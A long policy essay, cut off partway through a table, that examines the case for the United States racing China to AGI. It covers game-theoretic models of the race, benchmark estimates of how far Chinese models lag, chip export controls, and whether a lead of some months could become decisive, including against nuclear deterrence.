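# Racing China to AGI: What a US Strategy Would Have to Say About the Period After Taking the Lead

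## The argument for racing and the question it leaves open

Many American officials, company executives and writers hold that the United States must build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. In 2024 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asked the people who hold this view what they would do next. Suppose the United States has AGI "a year (or two at the most)" before China. Gwern wrote out the plan as he understood it:

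1. The United States races to AGI and wins.
2. Other countries now know that AGI is possible, can copy or steal much of the method, and start races of their own.
3. ???
4. Profit.

Gwern left step three blank because, he thought, the advocates of racing had not said what goes there. He tried some candidates himself: a hacking campaign against Chinese AI programmes, a UN ban on rival AGIs enforced by American air strikes, a licence for Beijing, or a year of fast growth until China catches up. He also asked who would carry out the plan, since those urging a race may not be in charge when it ends. He ruled out in advance the answer that a government could ask its AGIs for a strategy, because the advice would be useless if the only workable strategies were ones the government already refuses to carry out. This overlooks the possibility that a very capable system might find an option nobody has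 thought of, but a government can hardly justify a race today by an option it cannot describe.

When Gwern wrote, he believed that only the American side was racing. His question still applies if China is racing too, because an American win would leave China some months behind and catching up.

Those months are the lead, the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. The value of a twelve-month lead depends on what comes after AGI. Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than any human, though the Trump administration also uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence. AI systems that can do AI research build better AI systems, which then do the research faster, in a feedback loop that researchers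 call an intelligence explosion. If that happens, a country with a twelve-month lead could have superintelligence while its rival does not. If procurement, production and adoption slow everything down, as the sceptics the paper cites expect, the leader may only have somewhat better software.

### How the race became policy language

The idea reached Congress as a formal proposal in November 2024. It came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that reports to Congress each year on the security side of economic relations with China. The first of ten key recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating"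 for AI supplies, which would give the project national priority under the federal system for allocating defence orders. They defined AGI as systems that match or beat humans in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI in the ordinary sense. The contracts and the rating are both ways to get such a system, and the recommendation contains nothing on what Washington would do with it.

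The Commission also did not show that China was racing to build AGI, though one commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that it was. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely went through the 793-page report on the day it came out and found a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending the American programme. Lovely did not conclude that China was holding back, and a gap in one report could not establish that. But the commissioners were asking for a wartime-scale project, so one would expect them to present their evidence that China was racing. Its absence seems to have bothered few people in Washington. Axios (2025), which interviewed two commissioners the following February, reported a broad bipartisan appetite for outcompeting China.

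The Commission had taken up an existing fear that the US would lose an AI race to China. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces this fear to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Technology companies soon used it to their advantage. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, during the scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on American work in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google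 chief Eric Schmidt, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

Much of this was about technological competition in general. The idea of a race to AGI took hold after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. According to Transformer, three beliefs then became popular in US policy circles: AGI was close, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain a decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for superiority great enough for complete world domination. In 2024, two essays, one by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and one by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, brought similar ideas to a wide readership.

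Trump's officials still speak of a race, but several of them don't mean a race to AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, selling American chips to China can count as a success, whereas in a race to AGI it helps a rival. Officials in the same administration can therefore agree that America must win but disagree about most of the policies that follow.

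Transformer's article argues that the story of a race with China serves the companies that tell it. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, backed some of the groups that shaped Biden-era thinking. Companies can profit from a true claim, so the lobbying history does not settle whether China is racing. The article has more useful evidence on that question. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed national AI strategy, does not mention AGI, and the country's latest five-year plan promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, though they have far less money than their American competitors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blunter view, that the actual race to AGI is among mostly American companies.

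The Commission has since put other matters first. The USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) begins by recommending a single agency for export controls and sanctions. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* reported that a recommendation on the technology race, including AI, was in a classified annex. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the 2026 report, published on 18 November with 30 recommendations, again featured AI, chips and data security prominently.

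### Five premises

The case for racing looks simpler than it is. Mateusz, who writes for the research group Convergence Analysis, observes that people usually debate only its conclusion and leave the rest as background. He pulls apart four claims: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have one, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the cost, and that racing is still the best bet once rivals react. Arranged as the steps from the starting line to a good outcome, the argument has five premises:

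1. One country can get there first.
2. Its lead will be large enough to matter.
3. The leader can make its lead last.
4. Rivals cannot prevent this.
5. The winner will control the technology and use it well.

Gwern grants that the first premise is highly plausible, at least while only one side is racing. Rendall and colleagues caution that the first country may not be the United States.

The second premise is harder to support than it looks. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that no country really won the race for electricity, the car, or the computer. Some inventors got rich, but every developed country ended up with the technology, and the balance of power stayed roughly the same. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks that AI is normally like the stealth bomber, where a rival two years behind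 has a slightly worse version. The exception is if AI crosses a sharp threshold past which it rapidly improves itself. But such a jump would leave no time to test and correct the system as it improves, so the winner would also be most likely to lose control of it. Evidence for such a threshold therefore supports premise 2 but weakens premise 5.

Alexander draws the line too sharply, since AI's effects could fall somewhere between those of the stealth bomber and the singularity. A year of much faster weapons research could matter a great deal without any overnight leap, and he allows that even ordinary AI might change the outcome of a badly timed war. But he is still right that an advocate has to defend all the premises on the same picture of AI, rather than choosing whichever picture best suits each one.

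Premise 3 is Gwern's missing step. Some advocates will say they don't need it, because the United States needs to be first only so that China is not, and a year in which nobody can coerce the United States is worth having for its own sake. This defensive argument is more modest and probably more widely held, but its advocates also have to explain what happens after that year. By then China will have what the United States had a year earlier, so the outcome will depend on whether the United States has used the year to change the situation.

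Someone who gives each of the five premises a four-in-five chance of being true, and treats them as independent, should put the chance that all five hold at about one in three. The premises are not independent, so this figure only illustrates how quickly confidence falls when an argument needs several premises to hold. Racing could still be the right choice at low odds if the alternatives are worse, and how good the alternatives are depends partly on what the rival does.

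### The race as a game

Game theory models choices like this, in which each side's best move depends on the other's. In this example, two states each choose whether to race to build the most powerful AI or hold back. The table shows one state's payoffs, and the other state faces the same table. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
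| **Hold back** | 3 | 1 |
| **Race** | 4 or 2.5 | 2 |

Three of the four entries are fixed, and the fourth is what a state gets if it races alone and wins. If that entry is 4, racing gets a state 4 instead of 3 when the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 when the rival races. Racing is best whatever the rival does, so both states race and each gets 2, though each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and states that play a single round and cannot bind themselves have no way to avoid that outcome.

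If the fourth entry changes to 2.5, racing is still better when the rival races (2 against 1), but holding back is better when the rival holds back (3 against 2.5). Two outcomes are now stable, one in which both states race and one in which neither does, and both states prefer the second. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

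In the stag hunt, whether a state should hold back depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds. If the prize for racing alone were 2 instead of 2.5, the threshold would be one-half. As the prize approaches 3, the threshold approaches certainty. Above 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again, and racing is better whatever the value of *p*.

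Much therefore depends on the payoff assigned to winning, which has to cover everything that happens afterwards. If the leader uses its year's lead to secure a stable settlement on good terms, 4 may be too low. If it gets a year of growth and then faces a frightened equal, 2.5 looks generous. If it starts a war by attacking the rival's data centres, or loses control of its own system, the payoff may be negative. Nobody can set this payoff without saying what the winner does next. An advocate who calls the race a prisoner's dilemma and a critic who calls it a stag hunt have therefore both assumed some answer to Gwern's question, usually without stating it.

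The entry for holding back alone is similar. It is 1 because the state that held back is at the mercy of the state that raced. How bad that is depends on how the winner behaves, so China's entry depends on how it expects the United States to behave if it wins.

### The Manhattan Trap and the reply to it

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give the fullest argument that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions in the case for racing and ask what else follows. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to undo even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The other is that states are rational, understand this, and care above all about survival.

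The first consequence is war, because a rival that understands what the project would do to it has reason to attack the data centres and chip plants before the project is complete. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to avoid this and reject them all. The rival might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then it is not racing and there is no one to beat. The leader might work in secret, but the construction would be too large to hide. The rival might expect to win, but then the race is too close to leave the safety margin that a lead was supposed to provide. Spying doesn't solve the problem either, because a rival that succeeds keeps pace by theft and one that fails has more reason to attack.

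The same assumptions raise the danger of losing control. A system that could overwhelm every other military could also overwhelm its owner's. It would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to keep up, and the faster they grew, the less time there would be to work out how to control it. Even a system that obeys would be a threat at home. The few people in command of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens that the country has over its rivals, and a project run quickly and in secret would give courts and legislators little chance to restrain them. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a successful American project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

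Their payoff table for this gives each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Read in the usual order, the printed table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does. Their text describes the opposite, so the two figures were presumably swapped. With that correction, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is greater than one in nine. This is why they say that even far-from-perfect inspections could work. But the one-in-nine threshold depends on the chosen payoffs just as much as the earlier two-in-three threshold did.

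The step from the dangers to the table has a weak point. The dangers are worst when both sides race, but the entry that decides which game this is concerns a state that races alone. If its rival really has stopped, that state can go slowly and test its systems, which would push the prize back up, perhaps above 3. Katzke and Futerman can answer that the rival would respond once it noticed, and on their assumptions that seems right, but their argument then depends heavily on the threat of attack. The threat to democracy at home would remain in any case.

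Advocates mostly reply that a state cannot count on its rival's restraint. The stag hunt doesn't remove this worry, since a mutual race is stable there too and a state that stops alone does worse than one that keeps going. In one of Katzke and Futerman's own examples, Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if Washington does not. If Washington considers both outcomes equally disastrous, it builds. To change that decision, something has to bring the chance of China building it below 10%.

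Katzke and Futerman propose verification, though they accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work, because military and civilian uses look alike and inspections would reveal too much. They argue that a superintelligence project would stand out because it needs enormous data centres visible to satellites. But satellite images would not show whether the chips inside are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions, and the companies best placed to train one already make their living from answering customers' questions. Katzke and Futerman also note that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI cannot easily be counted, as planes or missiles can.

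Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a more recent model to try to establish when the reply holds. Their paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, starts from a claim by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The think tank cited the Alibaba head's roadmap to superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. In the model, a leader and a laggard each choose to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, how uncertain the technology is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how bad they believe an uncontrolled superintelligence would be.

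This produces four possible situations. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If they fear it somewhat less, they are in the stag hunt. If they are nearly level and fear being second more than they fear disaster, both race. In the fourth situation, the leader pauses but the laggard, seeing its chance, does not. American advocates of racing have this last situation in mind, and in the model it can arise between rational states. But it arises only if the laggard thinks a catastrophe would be fairly mild, so the advocates' argument depends on what Beijing believes about the risk.

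The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Two of its writers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the 15% figure is the writers' own reading of expert surveys. They concede that there now seems to be limited room for a moratorium, though they expect it to grow as governments become more afraid of losing control. The most useful part for American strategy may be the term for what the winner gains over the loser. Roussel and colleagues include in it how hostile the two states are, how far the benefits spill over to the loser, and how fast a win turns into military power. The smaller this gain is, the less the two states need to fear catastrophe for a pause to hold. The United States would make it easier for China to stop by convincing it that America would use a lead mildly and share the benefits, and harder by promising domination.

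## What counts as a lead and how long it lasts

How much a country gains from winning the race depends on what it leads in and for how long. People who say that America leads China in AI may mean that its companies have better models or own more computing power, that its economy uses AI more, or that its armed forces have fielded AI that China's cannot match. A country can have one of these leads without the others.

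Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, divide the contest into five races. The first is to build the best models. Three others are to bring AI into the national security agencies, spread it through the economy, and supply the rest of the world with chips, data centres and models. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which they want both countries to avoid. They think the United States may be narrowly ahead in the first race but is in a far more precarious position in the others.

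The widest American lead is probably in computing power, and spending gives a rough idea of its size. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a House committee in April that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend $53 billion over three years. The American companies' average annual spending would be about nine times Alibaba's. The gap in computing power may be even wider, because Chinese companies cannot legally import the best chips. But China has the advantage in electricity. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and over four years it has built as much capacity as the entire American grid has.

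It is less clear who leads in AI adoption. American AI companies earn far more, since most of their best models are available only to paying customers. But Chinese models have overtaken American ones in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. China also installs more industrial robots than any other country, as Kahl and Mitre point out, and has begun to run factories around the clock without human workers.

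Fielded military capability is the hardest of the four to compare from outside. Kahl and Mitre report that American security agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy slowly, while China's policy of civil-military fusion is meant to move commercial technology into the armed forces quickly. That advantage is hard to measure, but slow adoption can cancel a lead in models. If American companies are six months ahead, but the Pentagon takes two years to field a new model and the Chinese military takes one, China will field the equivalent system six months before the United States.

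### How far behind Chinese models are

Most published estimates compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best American models are closed and the best Chinese ones are mostly open, so the comparison is also a rough measure of the gap between the countries. The usual method is to take a new open model, find when a closed model first did as well, and count the months in between.

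Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Its *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, gives about three months for October 2025, so the gap had grown slightly. The index is imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3 that includes the 158.2 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some of the uncertainty probably moves all the scores together, in which case the difference between the two models is known more precisely than either score.

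CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a gap twice as large. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI's statistical model gives each AI system an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ. The chance of a right answer is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as θ − δ increases. CAISI estimated the abilities of 35 systems from their results on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 was only about two months behind.

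CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, and two of them were not public, which makes them harder for a company to train for. This probably matters a good deal, because *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum analysis, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, objects that a few differences in the choice of tests, including a private CAISI test, have a huge effect on the result, and that both CAISI and Epoch test coding with simple set-ups that lack the tools the models learned to use in training. Sources also disagree about the trend. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI's figures show the gap widening, while an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant.

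*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking skills. AISI gave two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks and several simulated networks to break into. It reported a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier and DeepSeek matched one from five months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek did worse than another seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier even at release, so the reported range seems to understate DeepSeek's lag. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them, and the networks have no active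 defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so its results may slightly underrate them.

Later tests have not settled how far Chinese models trail American ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test in July, in which Moonshot's newest model beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but remained well behind the American leaders. GLM-5.3 followed in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases the figure in its title on Epoch's cyber index. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, estimated about four months for the same model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The newspaper also reported two comparisons which show that a rival can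 be nearly level at one part of a job and far behind at the whole of it. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks in tests by the security firm Irregular, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment. But when Anthropic tested whether models could turn a software flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Anthropic's own restricted Mythos model in 14%.

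All these estimates give the age of the American model that a Chinese one has just matched, whereas the lead is the time China will need to match today's best American model. The two are equal only if Chinese companies make the same progress as fast as American companies did. Epoch's four-month lag came with a gap of eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Another reason for caution is that AISI's results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, which were some of the largest it had ever recorded. Unreleased models on either side could also make the lead longer or shorter than these estimates suggest.

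With those reservations, the best Chinese models in 2026 seem to have been about four to eight months behind the best released American ones. In posing the question, Gwern granted the United States a lead of one or two years.

### How a lead shrinks

The easiest way to catch up is to read what others publish. Chan notes that American companies have become less willing to share their research, but Chinese companies now produce and publish many methods themselves. DeepSeek, for example, developed a way to reduce the computation and memory a model needs, and other Chinese companies, including GLM's developer Z.ai, adopted it. American secrecy can therefore slow the spread of American ideas without cutting Chinese developers off from new methods.

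Another way is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns, which used networks of accounts to hide who was behind them. Chan wants such campaigns stopped, but thinks distillation can improve a model only so far and doesn't fully explain China's progress. Distillation also needs a better model to copy, so it is more useful for staying close to the leader than for overtaking it. An American company could protect its lead in models by keeping its best model for internal use, but it would lose revenue and customers, which can mean giving up some of the lead in use.

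Theft could close the gap much faster. Anyone who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would have that model at once, however long the lead had been, but would still need chips to run it and the skill to build its successor. Kahl and Mitre list intellectual property theft among the reasons China is catching up quickly, and they want stronger security at American laboratories and data centres.

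Chinese companies can also get computing power from abroad. Some comes from smuggled chips, but companies can rent chips in foreign data centres and use them over the internet. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, was already a top customer of several American cloud companies, and that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. It also reports a post on X in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese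 companies built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China. The claim needs confirmation.

### What export controls can hold back

Governments can control chips more easily than ideas, because chips are physical goods and only a few companies can make the best ones. The United States has therefore tried to preserve its lead mainly by restricting chips and the machines that make them. Companies found ways around the first rules, issued in October 2022, and Washington revised them a year later. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the new rules restricted chips based on their performance density instead of the speed of their connections to other chips, and required licences for exports to more countries through which chips might reach China. In December 2024 Washington tightened the controls on chipmaking.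 The AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan to sort all countries into tiers, never took effect in practice.

These rules left the rental route largely open. A data centre that was not Chinese-owned, in a country outside the licensing list, could buy American chips and rent them to a Chinese customer. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against this. According to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a guide by the law firm Katten, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. If the data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,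 Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and reports monthly.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is low, since large American data centres have hundreds of thousands of AI chips. The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so a company cannot avoid the threshold by splitting one big job between connected sites. It might still rent smaller amounts at many unconnected ones. BIS can also permit large rentals, since it will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

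Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence, which takes them to mid-February 2027, so nobody can yet know how well the rule works. If it ended all rentals, China would lose a quarter of its AI computing capacity, by the Institute for Progress's estimate. If that capacity would otherwise double every year, the loss would cause a one-time delay of about five months.

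Chan judges that the earlier controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term by making large-scale computing power harder to get, but are unlikely to stop it. They have also pushed China to make its own chips. Nvidia alone held 90% or more of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips had nearly 41% of it in 2025. Chinese chipmakers aim to raise output of advanced chips from 20,000 to 100,000 wafers a year within one or two years. But they cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits onto the chips, and the older machines waste more chips and raise the cost of each one. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to stay well behind Nvidia's.

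Some of this growth would have happened anyway, since China set a goal in 2014 of leading the world in chips. The steady gap between US and Chinese models is also inconclusive, because the controls may have achieved little or may be the reason Chinese companies haven't caught up. Whether the controls' benefits outweigh their drawbacks depends a good deal on when AGI arrives. If it arrives within a few years, the near-term delay matters most. If it takes fifteen years, the United States may have helped create a Chinese chip industry that it can no longer restrict.

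### What a lead of some months is worth

Suppose some measurable capability doubles every *D* months. A rival *L* months behind is where the leader was *L* months ago, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2 to the power *L*/*D*. The table gives this factor for three leads and three speeds of progress.

| Capability doubles every | 4-month lead | 12-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 months** | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |
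| **4 months** | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| **8 months** | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 |

With a doubling time of four months, a two-year lead makes the leader 64 times better, while the four-to-eight-month gaps measured in 2026 make it two to four times better. The doubling time also varies with the skill and the period. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. At that pace, the same gaps make the leader 1.4 to 2 times better.

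The table assumes that both countries progress at the same speed. The leader might instead start four months ahead, with both doubling every four months, and then use its AI to speed up its own research until it doubles every two. After a year it would be 16 times better than its rival, which would need 16 months at the old pace to reach that level. People who expect an intelligence explosion have this outcome in mind. If the leader instead slows to a doubling every eight months, its rival catches up after eight months. If both run into the same ceiling, the rival reaches it four months after the leader and the advantage disappears. A leader that stops work to test its systems loses a month of its lead for every month it stops, unless the rival stops too.

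The same two models can look far apart or almost equal, depending on the measure and on how hard the task is, so a score eight times higher doesn't make a country eight times as powerful. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 stands 460 points above DeepSeek V4, and every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high. But on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time, less than twice as often. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 78% to DeepSeek's 44% at rewriting programs in another language, and 100% to 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems.

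The size of a lead also depends on cost and quantity. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, hacking tasks that both models always solved cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 each with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Where a user can easily check whether an attempt has worked, about 45 cheap attempts may be worth more than one expensive one. The country with more chips can run more copies of its models, so an American lead in computing power could make a small lead in models count for more. Military power also depends on factories, stockpiles and trained crews, none of which doubles every four months.

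## Whether a lead can be made decisive

A country whose models are two to four times better than its rival's still has to turn them into power over it. The highest standard for such power is Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage, which he defined in 2014 as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, 2025).

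The power to destroy other countries is not enough to dominate them. Russia has that power but does not dominate any of its nuclear-armed rivals. According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may also require safety from attacks that rivals have not yet developed.

Military superiority is not enough to be decisive either, since the United States had it in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. Economic primacy is also not enough. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but Washington has little leverage over Moscow on the matters Russians care about most. A temporary edge may never become decisive. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, but never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union. These examples come from a March 2026 interview on the podcast 80,000 Hours with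 Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank.

Experts disagree about whether AI could meet Bostrom's standard, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts their views into three groups. Under the "dominance doctrine", the first state to build superintelligence could easily disable everyone else's defences. Believers in the "extinction doctrine" expect AI to become just as powerful, but think its makers would lose control of it. Under the "replacement doctrine", AI takes over much of the work people do now but doesn't produce weapons that let one state prevail over the rest. Racing for a decisive advantage makes sense only if the dominance doctrine is true, which requires the leader to keep control of its AI. This section assumes for now that the leader does.

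### From months of lead to decades of technology

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* makes the boldest case that a lead can be decisive. He argues that once AI can do research, the leader will have billions of automated scientists and engineers, who could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. A lead of one to three years would then be worth decades of weapons development.

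He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what such a gap can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition, with technology 20 to 30 years ahead, destroyed that army in 100 hours of ground combat. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. The Iraqis could have understood the coalition's guided bombs, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, so a weapon can be decisive even if the enemy could understand how it works.

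Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of even a few months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because AI systems could go from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman in that time.

But Aschenbrenner's argument about months needs a much faster explosion than his argument about years. If a century of progress took a decade, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of technology, about the gap in the Gulf War. The four to eight months by which Chinese models seem to trail would equal only three to seven years. To turn six months into 20 years, military research would have to run 40 times as fast as it did in the twentieth century. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress.

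The Gulf War comparison has another weakness. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and even so the coalition left Saddam Hussein in power.

### Finding every launcher

The political scientist James Fearon argues that AI will not undo the effects of nuclear weapons. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Before nuclear weapons, a state had to defeat its enemy's army before it could reach its enemy's people. Now a state that is losing on the battlefield can still destroy its enemy's cities. Fearon compares the old wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more can outbid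 a stronger one, which is how North Korea deters an American invasion despite its tiny economy.

To dominate a nuclear rival, then, the leading country has to take away the rival's second strike, its ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists what this would take. The attacker must keep the victim from launching as soon as it detects the attack. It must destroy the victim's submarines, mobile launchers and silos, and intercept any remaining missiles. Its own leaders must also overcome their reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

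Submarines are the hardest to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, which can sometimes pick up the wake of a moving submarine. Pimpale says the leader would have to build a dense constellation of radar satellites, another of laser satellites that can detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather, and fleets of underwater drones to follow each submarine. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. Pimpale expects AI to make military projects on this scale affordable by the mid-2030s.

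The other side would respond. Its navy could jam sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its own submarines in home waters, where it can protect them. Fearon relays a suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the nuclear powers could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

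AI looks better suited to finding the trucks that carry Chinese and Russian missiles. The United States probably already has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. If AI narrowed the search, an attacker would need fewer warheads to cover the places a launcher might be. Even without advanced AI, the defender could respond by hanging netting over roads, deploying dummy trucks, driving its launchers faster and, in a crisis, shooting down satellites.

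The attacker also has to destroy every target at once. Suppose its chance of destroying each target is the same, and each outcome is independent of the others. The table gives the chance that no target survives.

| Chance of destroying each target | 10 targets | 50 targets | 200 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **95%** | 60% | 8% | under 0.01% |
| **99%** | 90% | 61% | 13% |
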